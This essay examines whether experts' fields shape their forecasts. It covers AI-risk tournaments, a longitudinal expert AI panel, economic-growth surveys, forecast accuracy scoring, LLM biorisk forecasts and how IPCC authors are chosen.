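Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it for the details of the case. This works well for elections and border disputes. For AI, the two sides of the 2023 project started from different historical patterns. Sceptics began with the fact that the world usually changes slowly and dramatic predictions usually fail. Concerned participants began with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both patterns are real, but that doesn't settle which is the right comparison for a machine more capable than people.

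If reliance on base rates causes the gap, the groups' estimates should be closest where there is the most historical evidence. The results roughly fit this, since the groups were closest on nuclear war, which has decades of crises to study. Reliance on base rates would also explain why the ratio between the groups' estimates was similar for extinction by AI and by nuclear weapons, because neither has ever happened. Sceptics also said they would respond more to demonstrations than to theory, as one would expect from people who rely on base rates.

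The drawback is that forecasts built on base rates adjust slowly when the pace of events changes. In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The superforecasters were further off, but an error about mathematics does not show that their estimate of extinction risk was too low.

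*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a broader criticism that applies to both groups. It argues that people trust probabilities because they usually come from a grounded method, and that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to be useful for policy. Several participants in the 2023 project partly agreed, and one called a personal forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate". But some conclusions hold even if the numbers contain large errors. One sceptic thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should produce the same policy response, because both risks were far too high.

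### Is extinction a question about AI?

AI specialists know how to build AI systems, but whether such a system could kill everyone also depends on weapons, supply chains, governments and how people fight back. Some defenders of the superforecasters argue that predicting extinction is therefore partly geopolitical forecasting, in which AI specialists have no special authority and superforecasters have the better record.

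In their 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. AI specialists have a reasonable claim to expertise on the first two. The sceptics often relied on the other two, which are outside the specialists' field. They argued that people in remote places would be hard to kill and that governments would react to early warnings.

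The argument gives good reason to doubt that every part of an AI specialist's extinction estimate is expert judgment, but superforecasters' ability to predict how a society would respond to a new kind of adversary over 80 years is untested. A mixed panel could divide the question. AI specialists would estimate how capable and controllable the systems will be, while biologists, military analysts and forecasters would estimate what such systems could do to a population that was trying to stop them.

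## A panel of AI experts questioned repeatedly since 2025

The 2022 tournament had only 32 AI specialists, and it ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. In June 2025 the institute that ran it started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which sends the same people a new set of forecasting questions about once a month and should continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports the first three rounds, which 339 experts from four groups answered. Because all four groups answered the same questions, the panel allows a direct test of whether experts' fields affect their forecasts.

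### How the organisers chose the members

The organisers wanted to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. They drew up lists of about 4,000 names, and about 7% of them took part. Others joined on a member's recommendation.

| Group | Members | Where the organisers looked |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited authors, and authors of top-rated papers at leading AI conferences |
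| Industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading AI models, and staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, an existing panel of US economists, and attendees of conferences on AI |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Research staff of think tanks and similar institutions |

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions for comparison.

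The organisers sorted people into the four groups by current job rather than discipline, so a computer scientist who had moved from a university to an AI company counted as industry staff. Comparing computer scientists with industry staff therefore mostly compares employers. Of the six possible pairs of groups, only computer scientists and economists differ clearly in discipline.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, while the share of staff from the top AI companies fell from 18% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the answers, which reduced the share with ties to effective altruism to 12%. The median forecasts barely changed, so this self-selection seems to matter little for forecasts of AI progress, though it could matter more for forecasts of catastrophe. The tests for differences between groups used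 the unweighted answers.

The panel's members don't work in teams or debate, as the tournament's participants did, because debate settled so little in 2022. Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes. Experts receive $2,000 a year, and the organisers also award prizes for accuracy.

### Thirty-two differences out of 408

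A typical question is what share of American work hours AI will assist in 2030. Each member gives a median forecast, a low figure that they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The median expert's answer was 18%, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more.

To test whether experts' fields explained such disagreements, Murphy and colleagues took 14 questions on which either a higher or a lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. These gave 68 forecasts, counting each date and each of the three figures separately. Comparing every pair of the four groups on each forecast made 408 comparisons (68 × 6). In each, they tested statistically whether members of one group tended to give higher answers than members of the other.

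The groups differed significantly at the 5% level in 32 comparisons, or 7.8%. If there were no real differences, about 20 would be expected by chance. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the result is close to what chance would produce, and that it casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical of AI progress and company staff are optimistic about it.

Thirty-two significant results is still noticeably more than the 20 expected by chance. If the 408 tests were independent, chance would produce that many only about one time in a hundred. But the same people's answers appear in many of the tests, and someone who gives a high median for 2030 will usually give a high upper figure too. A group that happened to include a few extra optimists could therefore produce a dozen significant results. The count fits either no difference between the groups or a small one.

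The groups are also too small to reliably detect a modest difference. Two groups of 76 people have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference only if their averages are nearly half a standard deviation apart. That is about the size of the gap between developers and regulators in the nanotechnology survey, which had 404 respondents. The count also ignores direction, so it would not show if economists were slightly more cautious than everyone else on every question but never significantly so.

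### Experts and superforecasters

The difference between superforecasters and the panel's experts was somewhat larger. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 47 of the 68 forecasts (69%). Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 18 (26%) and more on 3 (4%).

Experts and superforecasters differed significantly in 31% of comparisons, against 7.8% for comparisons between groups of experts. Sample size explains little of the gap, because comparing 339 people with 60 is only slightly more sensitive than comparing 76 with 76. The four groups of experts therefore probably differ less from one another than experts as a whole differ from superforecasters.

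Even so, the typical difference between experts and superforecasters is small. A randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time. The two groups differed much more on a few questions. The median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic about drugs discovered with AI, expecting them to make up 45% of new drug sales in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

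The public differed from the experts more often, expecting less progress on 71% of the forecasts. However, a sample of 1,400 can reveal even small gaps. If one expert and one member of the public were picked at random, the expert would expect faster progress only about 58% of the time.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

Public statistics can answer a question about ride-hailing trips, but no statistic measures whether AI progress as a whole has been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". Murphy and colleagues wrote a description of each scenario, and the panel will decide at the end of 2030 which one fits best.

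The meaning of the forecasts is open to dispute. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert sees a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But they also report that the question asked what percentage of panelists will choose each scenario, and a forecast that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" is not the same as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

A panel member might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. She should then expect 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5% of the panel to choose "rapid", more than twice her own probability. The two figures would match if she expected the whole panel to recognise the truth.

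Someone has to judge such a broad description, though, and a vote gives the organisers a definite result to score. But a vote also makes the correct answer depend on who is on the panel. If computer scientists replaced many of the economists before 2030, the same state of the world could produce a different result. Reciprocal scoring in the tournament had a similar weakness, since it rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. The problem does not arise for a few other questions that are openly about opinion, such as how many panelists will see a certain weakness of AI systems as serious.

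### Harm and catastrophe in the 2026 forecasts

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the probability that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Members thought the most likely causes were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

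The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts on this question, the opposite of the tournament's result. The event is much smaller than a global catastrophe and resembles past industrial accidents and cyberattacks, so forecasters who start from base rates can use those cases.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. Members gave separate answers for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030 and a world of rapid progress. The experts' medians were:

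| Catastrophe from AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve for 2030 and by five for 2050 and 2100. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%.

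Members who disagreed about these numbers often agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The table combines all four groups of experts, so it can't show whether, for example, economists and computer scientists give different estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

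### Economists and AI specialists on growth and jobs

The clearest evidence of a difference between fields comes from a separate study of the American economy, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The study surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. Most analyses combined the industry staff and policy researchers as "AI experts".

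Participants first gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In the slow one, it is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. The average economist put rapid progress at 14%, moderate at 47% and slow at 39%. Participants then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario. The medians for the middle of the century were:

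| Group | Annual growth 2045–49, overall | Growth if progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, overall | Share if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Overall, the groups nearly agreed, but AI experts expected much more growth from rapid AI progress than economists did. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while one that grows by 5.3% almost triples.

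The same pattern appeared when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median forecast of growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid progress, was 4.0% among 54 economists, 5.5% among 51 computer scientists and 6.0% among 126 industry staff and policy researchers. The economists also agreed more with one another. The middle half of their answers ran from 3.1% to 5.6%, compared with 3.7% to 11.1% for the industry and policy group. The gap is probably real, since it has now appeared in two samples.

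In their written explanations for their lower figure, economists said that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy, chips and data centres would slow AI too. A panel with no economists might not hear this knowledge from their field. The same knowledge could also mislead economists if AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies did.

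Two samples from the same field can also differ as much as two fields do. The median economist in the panel's February survey gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the separate study. The panel's computer scientists gave it 15%, and its industry staff and policy researchers gave it 23%. Some of the difference between the two groups of economists may be due to timing, since the separate study began four months earlier.

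### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, not about what it will do to the economy. To test this, Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the economic forecasts into four parts.

Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it. With rapid progress, one expects 3% growth and the other 5%. Each economist's uncertainty about each growth forecast has a standard deviation of one percentage point.

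- Each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario contributes a variance of 1² = 1.
- Disagreement about the effects of rapid progress adds 0.2. The two forecasts of 3% and 5% each lie one point from their average, which is a variance of 1, and the scenario has a 20% weight.
- Uncertainty about which scenario will happen adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 2² = 0.64, because average growth is 4% in one and 2% in the other.
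- Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is adds nothing, because both said 20%.

The total is 1.84, and disagreement about effects accounts for 11% of it.

Now suppose the two agree about the effects, 4% growth with rapid progress and 2% without, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. They then expect growth of 2.2% and 2.6%, so a threefold difference in probability changes expected growth by only 0.4 percentage points. Each forecast is 0.2 points from the average, so disagreement about the pace of AI adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance, only 2% of a total of 1.64.

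Karger and colleagues did the same calculation with the economists' real forecasts. They fitted a curve to each person's low, middle and high figures, and treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario:

| Source of variance in the economists' forecasts | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Labour force share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
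| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth in 2025–29, disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that is about how AI will affect the economy. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong.

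Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario hides some disagreement about AI, but probably not much. The economist at the lower quartile gave slow progress a 17% chance, and the one at the upper quartile gave it 60%. Since economists expect about 0.6 points more growth from moderate progress than from slow, this gap changes expected growth by about a quarter of a point and accounts for less than 1% of the variance. A harder problem, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that two people may read the same description of rapid progress and imagine different machines. Some of what looks like disagreement about economics could then be disagreement about AI.

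None of the four parts measures the effect of field. Karger and colleagues say that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them, but the table comes from economists alone, so it cannot be used to test this. We can estimate the effect of field from the spread of the forecasts. For growth in the late 2040s, the standard deviation was 2.17 points among economists, 2.29 among AI experts and 2.24 for the two groups combined. Squaring these gives variances of 4.69, 5.23 and 5.03. If the groups had the same average forecast, the combined variance would be about 4.9, the weighted average of the first two. The difference between the groups therefore adds about 0.1, or 2% of the total.

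Most of that total is people's uncertainty about their own forecasts. Field explains about 8% of the disagreement between people for the late 2040s and almost none for 2025–29. These figures are probably a little low, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year, which lowers the forecasts of the most optimistic AI experts.

An expert's field explains so little of the variation in overall forecasts partly because economists and AI experts differ most about what would happen if AI advanced quickly, which both groups consider unlikely. Researchers who ask only for overall forecasts could therefore miss this large difference and conclude that the two groups agree.

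### Why the 2022 gap was so much larger

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at nearly six times the superforecasters' figure. One reason the panel's gaps look smaller is the way its organisers measure them. The tournament's gap on extinction from AI was only 2.6 percentage points, while on the panel's 2026 harm question, experts and superforecasters were 8 points apart and appeared to agree. The 2022 gap was larger in terms of odds, the measure that matters for rare events. The AI specialists' odds of extinction were eight times the superforecasters', whereas the superforecasters' odds of a harm event were 1.4 times the experts'.

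The type of question probably matters more. Most of the panel's questions are about things with past data, such as investment or electricity use, and members see that data before they answer. Superforecasters would look for it anyway, so showing it to everyone brings the experts closer to the superforecasters' method. Murphy and colleagues warn that this shared information makes the forecasts less independent.

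The economic study shows how strong the effect could be. All its groups, including the public, forecast annual growth of 2.4% or 2.5% up to 2030, and their screens displayed the recent average of 2.4%. Karger and colleagues suspect that the participants relied too heavily on the historical data. On questions that have a past figure to display, which extinction does not, agreement between fields may therefore show only that everyone started from the same number.

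The severity of the outcome matters too. The 2026 superforecasters gave a serious AI accident or attack a 70% chance. The sceptics in the 2023 follow-up to the tournament accepted that AI could do harm but doubted that it could kill everyone. If that is still the main disagreement, experts and superforecasters will agree about harms that kill 50 people and differ more as the death toll in the question rises.

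Recruitment may explain some of the difference. The panel's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid, while the tournament's AI specialists put it at 12% without that assumption. If each expert considers rapid progress the most dangerous scenario, the panel's overall median cannot be above 10% and is probably well below. So this broader group seems less worried than the specialists were in 2022, although AI has advanced enormously since then. Judging by the 2023 survey, the tournament's specialists were no more worried than AI researchers in general, so the difference may come from the panel's economists and policy researchers. The 408 comparisons could not have detected such a field effect because none of them was about catastrophe.

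The date is the hardest explanation to test. By 2026 experts and superforecasters had both been using capable AI systems for more than three years, which could have brought their views together. But the questions and the participants also changed, so the effect of time alone is unknown. The most direct test would compare the superforecasters' 2026 catastrophe estimates with those of each group of experts, because the catastrophe questions used the tournament's definition.

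## Whose forecasts have come true

A field effect matters more to a panel if one field's forecasts are more accurate than another's. Doubt about specialists' accuracy goes back to Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

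Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes how Tetlock tested experts' forecasts. Participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock then checked whether outcomes rated at 30% happened about 30% of the time, and whether people had given high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what did not. The experts were barely more accurate than if they had given each outcome a one-in-three chance, and less accurate than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. The experts were also no more accurate in their own area than outside it. Menand, in *Everybody’s an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as saying that we reach "diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly".

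Knowledge was not useless, since Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. The economist Bryan Caplan also objected that the test helped the random guesser, because the questions were hard and the narrow answer options excluded absurd predictions that would have lost points.

Tetlock later found a case where specialists did have an advantage. In 1988 and 1997 he had collected forecasts of nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in 2022 and 2023 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, when a case where proliferation happened was paired with one where it did not, specialists' 25-year forecasts gave the first a higher probability 97% of the time, compared with 89% for generalists. The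 specialists' advantage grew with the length of the forecast. But this measure only covers ranking, so a specialist whose probabilities were all ten times too high could still score 97%. That limit matters for extinction, where specialists and superforecasters disagree mainly about how high the probability is.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found few direct comparisons of experts and skilled forecasters. In the best study, health professionals and forecasters did about equally well. Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. The often-repeated figure of a 30% advantage for superforecasters over intelligence analysts is for a method that combined forecasts from a much wider pool, not for superforecasters alone.

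### How to score a probability

The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that superforecasters average 0.081 on one set of questions.

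In the 2022 tournament, domain experts put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, at 8.6%, and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. The experts' Brier score (lower is better) is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835, and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored better, with 0.0005 to the experts' 0.007.

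Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 8.6% can expect a score of 0.079 by saying so and a worse score of 0.083 by saying 2.3%. On average, the experts' 8.6% scores better than the superforecasters' 2.3% whenever the true chance is above about 5.5%, the midpoint between the two. A fair comparison needs many questions, because one event happening is not enough to tell whether its true chance was 5% or 50%.

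### The tournament three years later

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions were known. These questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's.

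Individuals in both groups did not forecast more accurately than two simple rules, one assuming no change and one continuing the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules tend to predict well.

The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each gave to the result that occurred:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
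|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the four together were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same improvements in language models probably contributed to all four, in which case the evidence is closer in strength to a single result, for which the ratio was between two and four.

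The experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than superforecasters in AI, where this made them more accurate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

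### AI and engineered epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI were to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

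Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, and the two groups' forecasts were again alike. OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The organisers had recruited biologists and biosecurity researchers, who are trained in what someone could do with a virus, but the date depended on the pace of AI, which was outside most panellists' fields.

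If the specialists meant what they said, they should now put the risk at 1.5%, even if they have learned nothing new about biology. But in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about almost the same event after o3 had passed the test, and the median was still 0.3%. The respondents may have been different people, and some may not have known about o3. People may also overstate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds.

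Parry and colleagues were mainly interested in a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, the forecasters estimated how many novices would complete all three tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
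|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, although the tasks came from their own field. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The trial was also a weak test of AI's usefulness, since the percentages correspond to only about five successes without AI and four with it.

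Most participants in the first study expected AI to take longer than it did to match the virologists on the test, but most forecasters in the second overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. A panel that responded to the first error by raising all its estimates of AI's effects would have made the second error worse.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers, as did superforecasters and the public. Among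 the experts, however, a quarter gave 30% or less for 2040 and another quarter gave 81% or more.

According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI seems to have solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In November, Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. A computer has checked every step of that proof.

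The panel's question, though, is about formal recognition. Panel member Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Recognition therefore cannot come before late 2028. In the one earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, recognition took seven years.

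Under these rules, the experts' 10% forecast for 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.01, which is nearly perfect, even though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the deadline. If the institute recognises one of the proofs by 2030, their 20% forecast will score 0.64. Mayland had read the rules and gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates, so if that happens he will score better than the experts on all three.

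The reasons panel members gave are more informative than the scores, because a score for the 2027 forecast does not distinguish between different arguments for a low probability. Many who gave low probabilities pointed to the institute's rules, and they may still be right about 2027. Others argued that AI could not produce the new concepts these problems require, and they were wrong.

AI researchers did no better. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, had given a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

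### Forecasts made since 2025

Other forecasts from this period were also too slow:

| Question | Forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard maths problems with known answers | 75% in 2030 (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
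| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts), 2033 (public) | About July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts come from Murphy and colleagues, and the revenue figures from Todd. The forecasts of task length come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panel members made them between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published the result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In November METR reported that AI could do tasks of up to 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate on a new set of tasks, so that figure can't be used to score these forecasts.

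Todd scored several groups' AI forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

This ranking fits the 2022 tournament but is less rigorous. Todd did not calculate a common score for all the groups, and company leaders' public remarks are not probabilities. Most of the questions also depend on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which Todd says was unclear in early 2025. People who expected it to last would have looked good on almost every benchmark and everyone else bad on all of them, whatever their field. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected little effect on economic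 growth and employment by now.

Specialists have sometimes been accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones about right overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covered a single year of forecasts from people who mostly worked on AI. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Three-quarters of them also saw more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. This shows that worried people can forecast AI well, but Epoch AI had no unworried group to compare them with.

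Superforecasters have also moved towards the experts. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them halved in nine months. This is better evidence that the gap has narrowed over time than any comparison between the tournament and the panel, because the same people answered the same question both times.

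The forecast about ForecastBench is unusual because it concerned the superforecasters' own skill. Their forecast came closest but was still about two years too late. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) warns against reading much into the milestone because many of the questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. Several superforecasters predicted an early date for that reason. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its objection is reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also interprets the results as equality, not a win for AI.

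### Accuracy about AI and the risk of catastrophe

The institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. With so few participants, the institute could have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one would probably have shown up. The best-scoring forecasters of the Active Site trial also differed only slightly from the whole group. Their median probability of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone.

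A forecast of catastrophe depends on much more than how capable AI becomes. The superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction when the tournament's organisers told them to assume that cheap AI would replace human labour by 2070, so by their own reasoning they should worry more if AI is arriving faster than they expected. Under the same assumption, though, the specialists' estimate was still six times as high. The specialists' better record of forecasting AI benchmarks does not explain this gap, which must come from other beliefs, such as how easily people could stop a dangerous system.

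Waiting will not soon show which group is right, either. The specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%. Suppose we start out thinking the two groups are equally likely to be right. If the century ends without a catastrophe, an outcome the specialists gave an 88% chance and the superforecasters 97.87%, our confidence in the specialists should fall only from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.9787), or about 47%.

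By 2030 there will be almost no evidence about which group's forecasts are better. The specialists put the risk of catastrophe by then at 0.35% and the superforecasters at 0.01%, so if none occurs, our confidence in the specialists would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A catastrophe before 2100 would raise that confidence to about 85%.

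## Who writes the IPCC reports

In the forecasting studies, every participant gave a separate answer, so researchers could compare fields directly. The IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes only text that its authors have agreed on. Researchers have therefore had to infer any effect of the authors' fields from author lists, CVs, references and drafts.

### From nomination to approved text

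The IPCC assesses existing research and does none of its own. It has published six assessments since 1990, each written by three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and how people can adapt, and Working Group III mitigation, or ways to limit climate change. The groups are similar in size. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) gives 233, 262 and 228 authors respectively for the Sixth Assessment.

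Scientists apply to a national office called a focal point, or colleagues nominate them. The office is often in the environment ministry or weather service, and it sends some of the names to the IPCC. Some governments only collect CVs, while others screen candidates first. Adam Standring, who studies the IPCC, told Tandon that in some countries candidates have to be "friendly" to the government. International organisations with observer status can also nominate people, so a candidate can bypass the national office.

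The IPCC's Bureau, which includes its chair, vice-chairs and the co-chairs of the working groups, makes the final choice of report authors. For the Sixth Assessment, it chose 721 of 2,858 nominees. Crippa and Bayer (2026) explain in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that the Bureau selects mainly on expertise but also tries to balance regions, gender, earlier IPCC experience, and scientific, technical and socio-economic views.

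Teams of authors write the chapters, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. The IPCC publishes the experts' comments with the authors' replies. One reviewer of the Fifth Assessment's chapter on ice asked the authors to report ice losses over the same periods throughout, and they promised to do so where published data allowed.

IPCC authors attach phrases such as "high confidence" to their findings, depending on how much good evidence there is and how far the studies agree. They choose these phrases through discussion. In an expert elicitation, an analyst can remove one field's estimates and recalculate the average, but nobody can remove one field's influence from a phrase chosen this way.

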